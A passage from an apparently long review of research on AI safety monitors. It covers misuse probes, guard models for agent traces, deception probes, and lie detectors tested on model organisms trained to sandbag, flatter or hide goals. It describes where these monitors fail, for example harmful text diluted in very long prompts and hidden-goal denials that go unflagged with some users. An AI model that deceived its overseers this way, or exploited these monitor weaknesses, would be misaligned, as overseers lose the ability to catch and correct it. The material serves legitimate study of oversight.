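Suppose that every token in a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. A 50-token attack in a 100-token prompt gives an average of

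(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5

and sets off the alarm. The same attack in a 900,000-token prompt gives

(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 1) / 900,000 = −0.9997

Without the attack, the average would have been −1. The harmful passage would have to fill more than a fifth of the prompt, or 180,000 tokens, to set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because ordinary differences between code repositories would probably change the average by far more than 0.0003.

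An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, with learned weights that are higher for the most relevant tokens. The same problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the attack accounts for 99.9% of the total weight in the 100-token prompt. In the 900,000-token prompt, it accounts for only 5% because there are so many harmless tokens. The weighted average is −0.74, so the probe still raises no alarm.

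A windowed maximum avoids this dilution. The probe averages the scores within each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens, and takes the highest of these averages:

score = max over *t* of ( *s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ₊₉ ) / 10

A window inside the harmful passage has an average of 4, no matter how much code surrounds the passage. The rolling-window probe in the table uses ten-token windows, with learned weights for the tokens in each window.

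### Why some maximum probes flag most long prompts

A simpler solution is to take the highest score of any single token. Kramár and colleagues tested five probes that did this. Each probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds together the highest token score from each head. All five missed fewer than 2% of the long attacks, but they flagged between 1.9% and 82% of the harmless long prompts.

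The reason is that a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. If two harmless tokens in a million score above the threshold, the probability of a false alarm on a prompt of *n* harmless tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000002)ⁿ

if the tokens are independent. This is 0.2% for 1,000 tokens and 83% for 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, so the probability would rise more slowly, but a probe can still seem excellent on short prompts and be useless on long ones. The worst of the five flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of harmless long ones. The researchers had built the long prompts from the same pool of coding requests, so the added code is the most likely cause of the difference.

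Averaging over a window makes the maximum less sensitive to stray tokens. A harmless token with a score of 4 would set off an alarm by itself, but averaged with nine tokens that score −1, it gives −0.5, which is below the threshold. The rolling-window probe's false alarm rate therefore rose only slightly with length, from 0.7% to 1.2%.

A company could also set a separate, higher threshold for long prompts. That might make some of the maximum probes usable, but the company would need a collection of long prompts to set the threshold.

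### The cost of training on long prompts

The most direct solution is to include long prompts in the training data. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the attention probe missed 1.3% of the long attacks instead of 87.9%, and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. The probe had therefore failed because its training data contained only short prompts, not because its design prevented it from handling long ones.

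But training this way cost 22 times as much. The internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of the training chips, so the researchers had to build a system that moved them in and out. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. The weighted average of all its test errors was 2.6%, compared with 2.4% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. The saving matters to a developer who wants to try many designs. In one automated search, the researchers generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs.

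The researchers also compared the designs on public datasets where the training and test cases came from the same source, using Google's Gemma 2 model. The ordinary attention probe had the highest median AUROC, 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling-window probe. A developer with only these results would have slightly preferred the ordinary attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks.

No monitor was best on every kind of prompt. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A moving-average probe missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security, though the 75% figure seems to be based on only 61 conversations. Probes and text classifiers are both still poor at withstanding deliberate evasion.

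Probes and text classifiers can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reads the prompts the probe scores in the middle. When Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 8% of the prompts, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. A cascade that sent fewer prompts to Flash still had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The cascade clearly saves money, but its gain in accuracy is uncertain, because the researchers chose the best share of prompts to send to Flash by comparing results on the test data, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

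### Setting a threshold on one kind of prompt and using it on another

Every probe needs a threshold, and the researchers set theirs using only short prompts. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates:

weighted error = Σ *w*ᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The data for setting the threshold contained no harmless security questions, so in practice the formula was

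(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55

Raising the threshold is worthwhile under this formula if it adds fewer than ten percentage points to the false negative rate for each point it removes from the false positive rate.

Google's weights apply to error rates, not to individual prompts, so weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the false negative rate does not make a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. Suppose that 100 prompts in a million are attacks. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point then adds about 10,000 false alarms, while raising the false negative rate by ten points adds ten missed attacks. The formula treats these increases as equally bad, so each missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as rare, each missed attack would count as much as 10,000 false alarms. A company that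 copies the weights to a product with a different attack rate therefore unintentionally changes the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

The choice of weights greatly affects the results. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but changed it because the probes missed too many. The table compares the results for the rolling-window probe.

| | Weight of 1 for missed attacks | Weight of 5 for missed attacks |
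|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A single weighted figure can also hide a serious failure. Under the original weights, the attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a weighted test error of 0.94%, but the probe missed 92% of the long attacks and Pro missed 13%. The probe matched Pro overall because it raised fewer false alarms, which were weighted heavily enough to offset the attacks it missed. A company that cares about long prompts has to check the error rates for them separately.

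The researchers also trained 100 copies of each probe, differing only in the random seed, and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on short prompts. This helped on average, but the chosen copy was often far from the best. For one design, the median copy had a test error of 7.6%, the chosen copy 4.5% and the best copy 2.2%. For another, the chosen copy was slightly worse than the median. The short prompts could not show which copies would work well on the new prompts, which is the same underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in medical images.

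Changing the design affected test error more than changing the seed did. The median copy of the mean linear probe had a test error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the median copy of the best design.

### Probes trained on invented conversations

McKenzie and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a different target. Their probes flag "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, in which a language model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Most of these conversations are innocent, so a flag is meant only to mark a conversation for a closer look.

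The researchers had no real examples to train on, so they asked GPT-4o to invent pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages that people in those situations might send. The 8,000 messages varied in tone, length, style and language. The researchers trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. Five contained real text, including doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health and attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots. The sixth contained synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools.

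The attention probe was trained entirely on synthetic messages. It had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and still ranked real conversations well, with a mean of 0.916 on the six outside datasets. The drop of about 0.08 is larger than the average of 0.037 for intensive care models, but those models were usually trained on one set of real patients and tested on another.

The probe had also learned more than a list of alarming words. A classifier that only counted words could sort the synthetic messages with 89% accuracy, which suggests that words such as "crisis" and "minor" were enough to classify many of them. But on the outside datasets, a similar classifier did far worse than the probe. The probe still sometimes relied on single words. It flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message without the word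 "emergency".

The researchers had used separate samples from four of the six datasets while developing their monitors, for example to decide which probe to favour, and kept the other two untouched until the end. On one of these two, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and did better than every text classifier in the comparison except Llama-3.3-70B itself. On the other, the mental health posts, it did worse than all the text classifiers. It often flagged very short posts that gave no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

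The labels probably made the test easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the outside datasets, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, which would raise its score on the test. The researchers also dropped any conversation that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, although a monitor in use has to score those too. To check the labels, they rated 20 conversations from each dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, but with each other only 78%. So GPT-4o's labels seem reasonable, but people disagree about what counts as high stakes, and another company might define it differently.

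A mean AUROC of 0.916 also looks less impressive at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best text classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if each alarm affected a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, with a false positive rate of perhaps 20 to 40%, and having a larger model check what it flags. Achieving even that rate would require suitable data for setting the threshold. On most of the outside datasets, the probes rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did, so with a threshold taken from the synthetic messages, they would probably miss more high-stakes conversations than expected.

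The windowed maximum, which worked very well on Gemini's long prompts, did worse here than averaging. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a maximum reflects only its most alarming part. The inputs were also short, averaging between 23 and 804 tokens depending on the dataset, so averaging diluted high scores very little. The best way to combine token scores therefore depends on where a company will use the probe, and a company whose users send long prompts can't identify it by testing on short ones alone.

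### Text classifiers in new formats

Text classifiers already had trouble with data from new sources before probes were in common use. In 2023, Zi Lin and colleagues released *ToxicChat*, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot. Filters trained on social media did poorly on it, because people word harmful requests to a chatbot differently from insults to each other online. For example, a polite request to write something abusive may contain no abusive words.

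Developers now train guard models on chatbot conversations, and *ToxicChat* has become a standard test. The same problem has returned with AI agents, which use software tools to take actions. The record of an agent's work, called a trace, may include instructions, searches, code and error messages, and the harmful step may be a single action in the middle. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on both the familiar formats and the newer ones.

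They report results as F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. If TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases, then

F1 = 100 × 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model from Alibaba, scored between 75 (on *ToxicChat*) and 85 out of 100 on four collections of prompts. On four collections of chatbot responses, it scored between 66 and 86. The response collections differ in their labels, their share of unsafe responses, and probably which models wrote them, so we can't tell from this range how much the choice of model being monitored affects the score.

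The next table gives F1 scores for the newer formats. ATBench contains agent traces. PolicyGuardBench also contains traces, but the monitor must judge whether each one breaks a particular written policy. DynaBench uses the same task for conversations and other exchanges, with policies that change from case to case.

| Monitor | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
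| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The first two are general guard models for prompts and responses. If all of Qwen3Guard's alarms were correct, its score of 9.8 on agent traces means it caught only about 5% of the unsafe ones. The next three are specialists, and each did better than the other guard models on the benchmark built by its own developers or by a team that shared some members with them. PolicyGuard scored 87.6 on its own benchmark and 7.1 on ATBench. Anyone choosing a guard model from its developers' results would have had little warning of such a drop.

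Much of the drop may come from a change in the definition of danger, as well as from the change of format. An agent trace can count as unsafe because the agent used the wrong tool or acted without approval, and a guard model for harmful content was never meant to detect that. On the other two benchmarks, the policy defines what a violation is. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to present the same harmful request in each format and keep the label the same.

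Pham and colleagues used this idea for training. They took 1,000 cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations, agent traces and traces of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard on these rewrites, with an extra objective that made its internal representations of the same case more similar across formats. The resulting model, UniGuard, scored 66.4 on ATBench, up from 9.8. Training on the same data without either the extra objective or the method's adjustment to the model's confidence gave a score of 46.7, so most of the improvement came from training on the new formats.

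UniGuard's score on the older collections fell by only 0.35 points on average, although four of the datasets in that comparison had also supplied some of its training cases.

A monitor with an F1 of 66.4 could still be poor. If half the traces in a test are unsafe, a monitor that flags every trace has an F1 of 66.7. The paper's main results don't give sensitivity and false positive rate separately, so readers can't tell from them how much better UniGuard is than such a monitor. F1 also changes with the share of unsafe cases, as positive predictive value does, so it is a poor measure for comparing benchmarks or predicting performance on live traffic.

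The study also tested whether a confidence threshold carries over to a new format. UniGuard was meant to decide cases alone when its confidence met the threshold and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. The researchers used data in the training formats to set the threshold so that UniGuard would decide at least 80% of cases. They did this for the full model and for a version trained without the penalty for misplaced confidence.

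| Benchmark | Cases decided, full model | F1 on those cases | Cases decided, without confidence training | F1 on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 75 | 34% | 88 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 67 | 42% | 80 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 82 | 41% | 85 |

Without the confidence training, the model referred more than half the cases in every new format to reviewers, so a company that had hired reviewers for 20% of its traffic would have needed about three times as many. The full model's referral rate was much closer to 20%, but its decisions were less accurate because it also decided harder cases. On PolicyGuardBench, it decided 78% of cases with an F1 of only 67, so a company with that kind of traffic might prefer the version that refers more cases.

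## Monitors of deception and other model behaviour, tested on other models

Lies are harder to label than requests for malware, which an annotator can usually recognise by reading the prompt. The annotator has to know what the model believed to tell whether a false answer is a lie, and the text may not show that. Language models also seldom lie unprompted. Researchers therefore instruct models to lie, write lies for them or train them to lie, and hope that a detector built on these examples will catch a model that lies without being made to.

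Detectors have often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of artificial lie to another. But some of the models in these tests may not have been lying, in which case the detectors were right not to flag their answers.

### When a false answer is not a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. They use "strategic deception" to mean a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve an end. They describe three ways an apparent example can mislead.

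A model that appears to deceive may be acting by reflex. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, without any idea of what the predator believes. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to a name.

A model that gives a false answer may be playing a part. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing the agent snapping to attention. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

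The prompt may also change what the model believes. Gemini dropped its MASK roles almost every time the researchers told it to stop role-playing. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini retract the claim. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so its answer was false but sincere.

Many researchers avoid the question of motive by defining a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. They still have to establish what the model believes, and a detector built on this definition will miss a model that misleads people with true statements.

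### Moving a probe from one kind of lie to another

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential method for training deception probes in 2025. The researcher gives the model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the model's internal states in the two cases.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests such probes on 72,863 lies and honest answers. Four open-weight models wrote the responses themselves, and the seven datasets cover situations such as insider trading and direct instructions to lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes trained on instruction pairs had balanced accuracies near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

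In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. Reversing its scores would have given 0.88, but a developer without labelled lies of this kind wouldn't know to reverse them. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

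Even a good ranking on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector can recognise lying. Llama denied knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies, so a rule that flags every such denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any internal states. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Detectors built from deceptive role-play did no better on these than random directions in the model's internal states. A detector built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

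In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar built three datasets of 2,000 examples each, trained a probe on each and tested every probe on all three. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model.

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | Answers that contradict a belief (MASK) |
|---|---|---|---|
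| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict a belief (MASK) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In every row, the detector would have looked perfect if tested only on held-out data from the same dataset. One reason for the failures is that the probe in the first row seems to have learned to recognise the instruction to lie. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes for two sizes of model separated these examples from honest ones as easily as they separated real lies. A model that lies without being told to may not produce the signal that such a probe detects.

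Kumar also had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate, poetic and sarcastic. On these answers, the mean AUROC of the probe for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485. In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and reported a mean AUROC of 0.983 on the other four.

Only part of that recovery came from the extra training. The second experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe with no style training already averaged an AUROC of 0.92 across the eight styles. On the four held-out styles, the training raised the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.98. The two layers were almost equally good on clean data (0.993 and 1.000), so a developer with only clean data could easily have picked the more fragile layer.

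*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, to find out which choices affect their performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. The paper then tested probes on ten datasets of responses the model wrote itself.

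| Instructions used in training | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The original wording | 0.689 |
| The best single wording on a validation set | 0.721 |
| The best wording for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Probes trained on examples from the test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The internal states therefore contained the necessary information, but probes trained on other data had not learned to use it. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

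The last row of the table is optimistic because the researchers chose each wording after seeing the results. When they chose the best wording on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Natarajan and colleagues advise companies to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. They tested this on artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the original one for 12 kinds but was among the best three for only eight. The advice is also of limited use to a company that fears a model with unknown aims, because the company can't name the kind of deception in advance.

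An alternative is to train a probe on many kinds of lie at once. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on several other kinds, but a probe trained on all of them together did well on each. This shows that one probe can cover several known kinds of lie, but not whether it would cover a new one.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether eight earlier probes detect falsehood or something that usually accompanies it. In one test, a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers supply either "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the formatting instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer. Two similar tests separate truth from likely wording and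 from the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 responses from three models, some written as ordinary assistants and others as characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false claims. These results depend on the definition of a lie. They count a claim as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but someone who thinks role-play changes a model's beliefs could call some of the same answers sincere. The arithmetic test doesn't have this problem. A new probe, whose training data included correct answers that break an instruction, passed all three tests, but its designers had also designed the tests.

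### A threshold error in an earlier result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the work, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. After they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in the role-playing dataset, down from 96%.

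The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens. To get a false positive rate of 1%, a developer should set the threshold so that 1% of harmless responses have an average above it. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the individual token scores.

An invented example shows how this can set the threshold too low. Suppose that 95 harmless responses have 200 tokens each and five have 10 tokens each, and that every token in the short responses scores higher than any token in the long ones. The short responses contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the 99th percentile of token scores falls below all of theirs. All five then raise false alarms, for a false positive rate of at least 5%. Cooney and colleagues do not say whether short responses caused the actual error. They note that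 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found the threshold unstable, because small changes such as using a different layer greatly affected sensitivity.

### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney, Africa and Irving work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their study, published in June 2026, compared four detectors:

- The **reasoning judge** is a second language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the subject model's written reasoning and its answer. It does not see any instruction to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.
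- The **Apollo probe** follows the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The **Did-You-Lie probe** is new. After the subject model has answered, the researchers ask it whether it lied, and the probe reads its internal state as it says yes or no. The training examples include models that confess and models that keep up the lie.
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. It looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

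The researchers trained the last three separately for each subject model, and set their thresholds to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions.

The test on prompted lies used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each question was then asked with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that encourage lying, which gave about 5,000 examples. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

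All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Across the 31 open-weight models, the Spearman correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. A correlation of 1 would mean that the detector was always more accurate on the more capable of any two models.

Part of the trend for the reasoning judge may be due to whether a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.85 or more on nearly all the models, but between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. These four models don't write out their reasoning first, so the judge had little to assess. They are also among the least capable in the study, but the judge scored 0.85 and 0.87 on two small Qwen models that have similar capability scores and do write out their reasoning.

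### Lies that come from training

The test on trained lies used seven hidden behaviours: inventing citations when asked about AI safety, promoting the model over its competitors, avoiding helping with anything that might increase animal suffering, flattering users who seem to work at Anthropic, treating the user as a woman, treating the user as a man, and deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English. The researchers trained each behaviour into Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 resulting model organisms did not lie consistently, which left 13.

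Each model organism answered direct questions about its hidden behaviour, which it denies, and about behaviours it doesn't have, which it can deny honestly. For example, the models with a belief about the user's gender were asked whether they knew the user's gender and whether they knew the user's hair colour.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
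|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The figures are medians. The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues say the prompted results come from the same base models, but their appendix gives different figures for those two models, 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions. The drop is large with either set.

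The Apollo probe kept more of its ability to rank answers than its balanced accuracy suggests. If honest and lying scores have normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold for its AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The probe reached only 0.52, so a badly placed threshold probably accounts for much of its failure. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was close to the best its ranking allowed.

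A further experiment separated the effect of training from the effect of the behaviour. The researchers gave Qwen 3.5 27B a prompt describing the hidden belief about the user's gender, so that it told the same lies without special training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.50, so they couldn't detect this style of lie whether it came from training or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained model.

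Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". They think detectors could still contribute to an audit alongside other evidence. Even this assumes that nobody has trained the model to evade the detectors, a case the study did not test.

### Showing that a model believes the opposite

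To check that their models believed the opposite of what they said, Cooney and colleagues kept a test answer only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on written reasoning, so the models might have learned to recite it without holding the belief.

They therefore tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training, where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. On 94% of new questions, including a puzzle disguised as part of a hedge-fund interview, the maths organism reasoned about underperforming. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. A perfect score isn't necessary, because a model can often answer such questions without using the belief. An earlier organism, trained by another team to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

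This procedure is circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has detected, which excludes any lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning. The procedure also favours the reasoning judge, which reads the same evidence the researchers used to select the lies. The judge's score of 0.82 is partly a result of this selection.

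Without any such check, however, a poor result is hard to interpret. Suppose a test contains 100 answers labelled as lies, but the model sincerely believes 40 of them. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 60 and no honest answers, so its balanced accuracy would be 0.80. If the model believed all 100, the detector's balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

Cooney and colleagues found signs of this problem in earlier tests. The makers of several families of model organisms had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One team wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). Many of the organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, which also gives unreliable answers about itself. Before any special training, its answers reported behaviours it didn't have on 17.5 to 20% of questions, compared with 0 to 2.5% for the two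 Qwen models.

Some labels in Liars' Bench may also be wrong because one of its datasets marks incorrect answers as correct. In that dataset, a model counts as lying if it gives the wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it answers correctly in harmless contexts. When a language model checked Llama's responses, its judgments conflicted with the labels of 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest answers, because it marked the dataset's answer as incorrect. The checker could be mistaken, but the researchers' spot checks of the source questions found a similarly high error rate. Label errors may therefore explain part of the poor performance on Liars' Bench.

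### A larger training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the institute's model organisms, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, with much better results. The researchers trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. In about half of the transcripts, a model says something false, usually by contradicting something earlier in the conversation, and in the rest it is honest. For example, they took a conversation with a known false answer, added the question "Did you answer accurately?" and supplied the reply "Yes". Labels made this way are valid for any competent model, so one dataset can be used for many models.

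The researchers' best-known probe design is a small neural network that reads several layers and many tokens. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight model organisms, including one they made themselves. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

The training set may not explain the improvement over the AUROC of 0.75 in the earlier study. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and measuring how strongly it leaned towards admitting the lie. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The test was also somewhat different from the earlier one, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the reasoning and honest denials that it had not flagged, which removes many doubtful cases.

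One suggested explanation is that the maths organism did not believe it had a hidden goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of its behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but it does not fit easily with how the test cases were selected, since the monitor had classified these denials as lies based on the reasoning.

Two other tests came closer to real use. One used 90 politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often repeat official positions. Nobody had trained these models to lie for the test. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, but the researchers had excluded answers that a judge considered neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, so detecting deception in real use would be harder.

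The other test used AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their main one. On one collection of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The agents were still following instructions to misbehave. On the second collection, the researchers also asked the agent specifically about a "hidden side task", because more general questions caused false alarms.

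Hollinsworth and colleagues found a limit to the probe when they tested it on their own model organism, which steers business customers towards a fictional company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. At a false positive rate of about 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have had no warning.

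### Responses the model wrote and responses it did not

On-policy data are responses the subject model wrote itself. Off-policy data are responses from people, scripts or other models, which the researcher feeds through the subject model to record its internal states. Off-policy data are much easier to get when a model seldom misbehaves. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that training data for probes are almost always synthetic.

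Another shortcut is possible when the honest examples are the model's own words and the deceptive ones come from a script. A probe can then separate them by detecting text that the model would have been unlikely to write, but it would fail on a real lie, which the model writes itself. To prevent this, Hollinsworth and colleagues included both on-policy and off-policy examples in the parts of their dataset that used models' own responses.

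Kirch and colleagues studied how off-policy training data affects probes for eight behaviours, using four ways of generating the training responses. Al Zami and colleagues cite this study as evidence that probes perform worse when trained on text the subject model did not write. Kirch and colleagues also propose a test set of responses in which the model has an incentive to show the behaviour. Such responses are more realistic than scripted ones and easier to obtain than misbehaviour that occurs without any incentive.

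Off-policy training can still produce probes that work on agents' own actions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found using transcripts that were off-policy for almost every model they tested. Performance kept improving as they increased the number of examples from about 3,000 to 153,000, so a large and varied collection may make up for some of the mismatch. It is unlikely to remove the problem, and Kramár and colleagues still describe robustness to distribution shift as difficult for Google's misuse probes.

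In a related experiment, on-policy text helped only a little. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes training a language model to interpret another model's internal states. Replacing some of the web text in the training data with the subject model's own reasoning raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

### Retesting monitors that read reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning needs no access to the model's internal states, so a company can use it on a new model without retraining the monitor. But the new model may write down less of what influences its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that monitorability had decreased. After such a change, a company can't safely assume that a miss rate measured on an older model still applies.

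Cooney and colleagues show how much a detector's balanced accuracy on prompted lies can change between two models from the same developer.

| Older and newer model | Reasoning judge | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| MiniMax M2, MiniMax M2.7 | 0.74 → 0.86 | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.84 |
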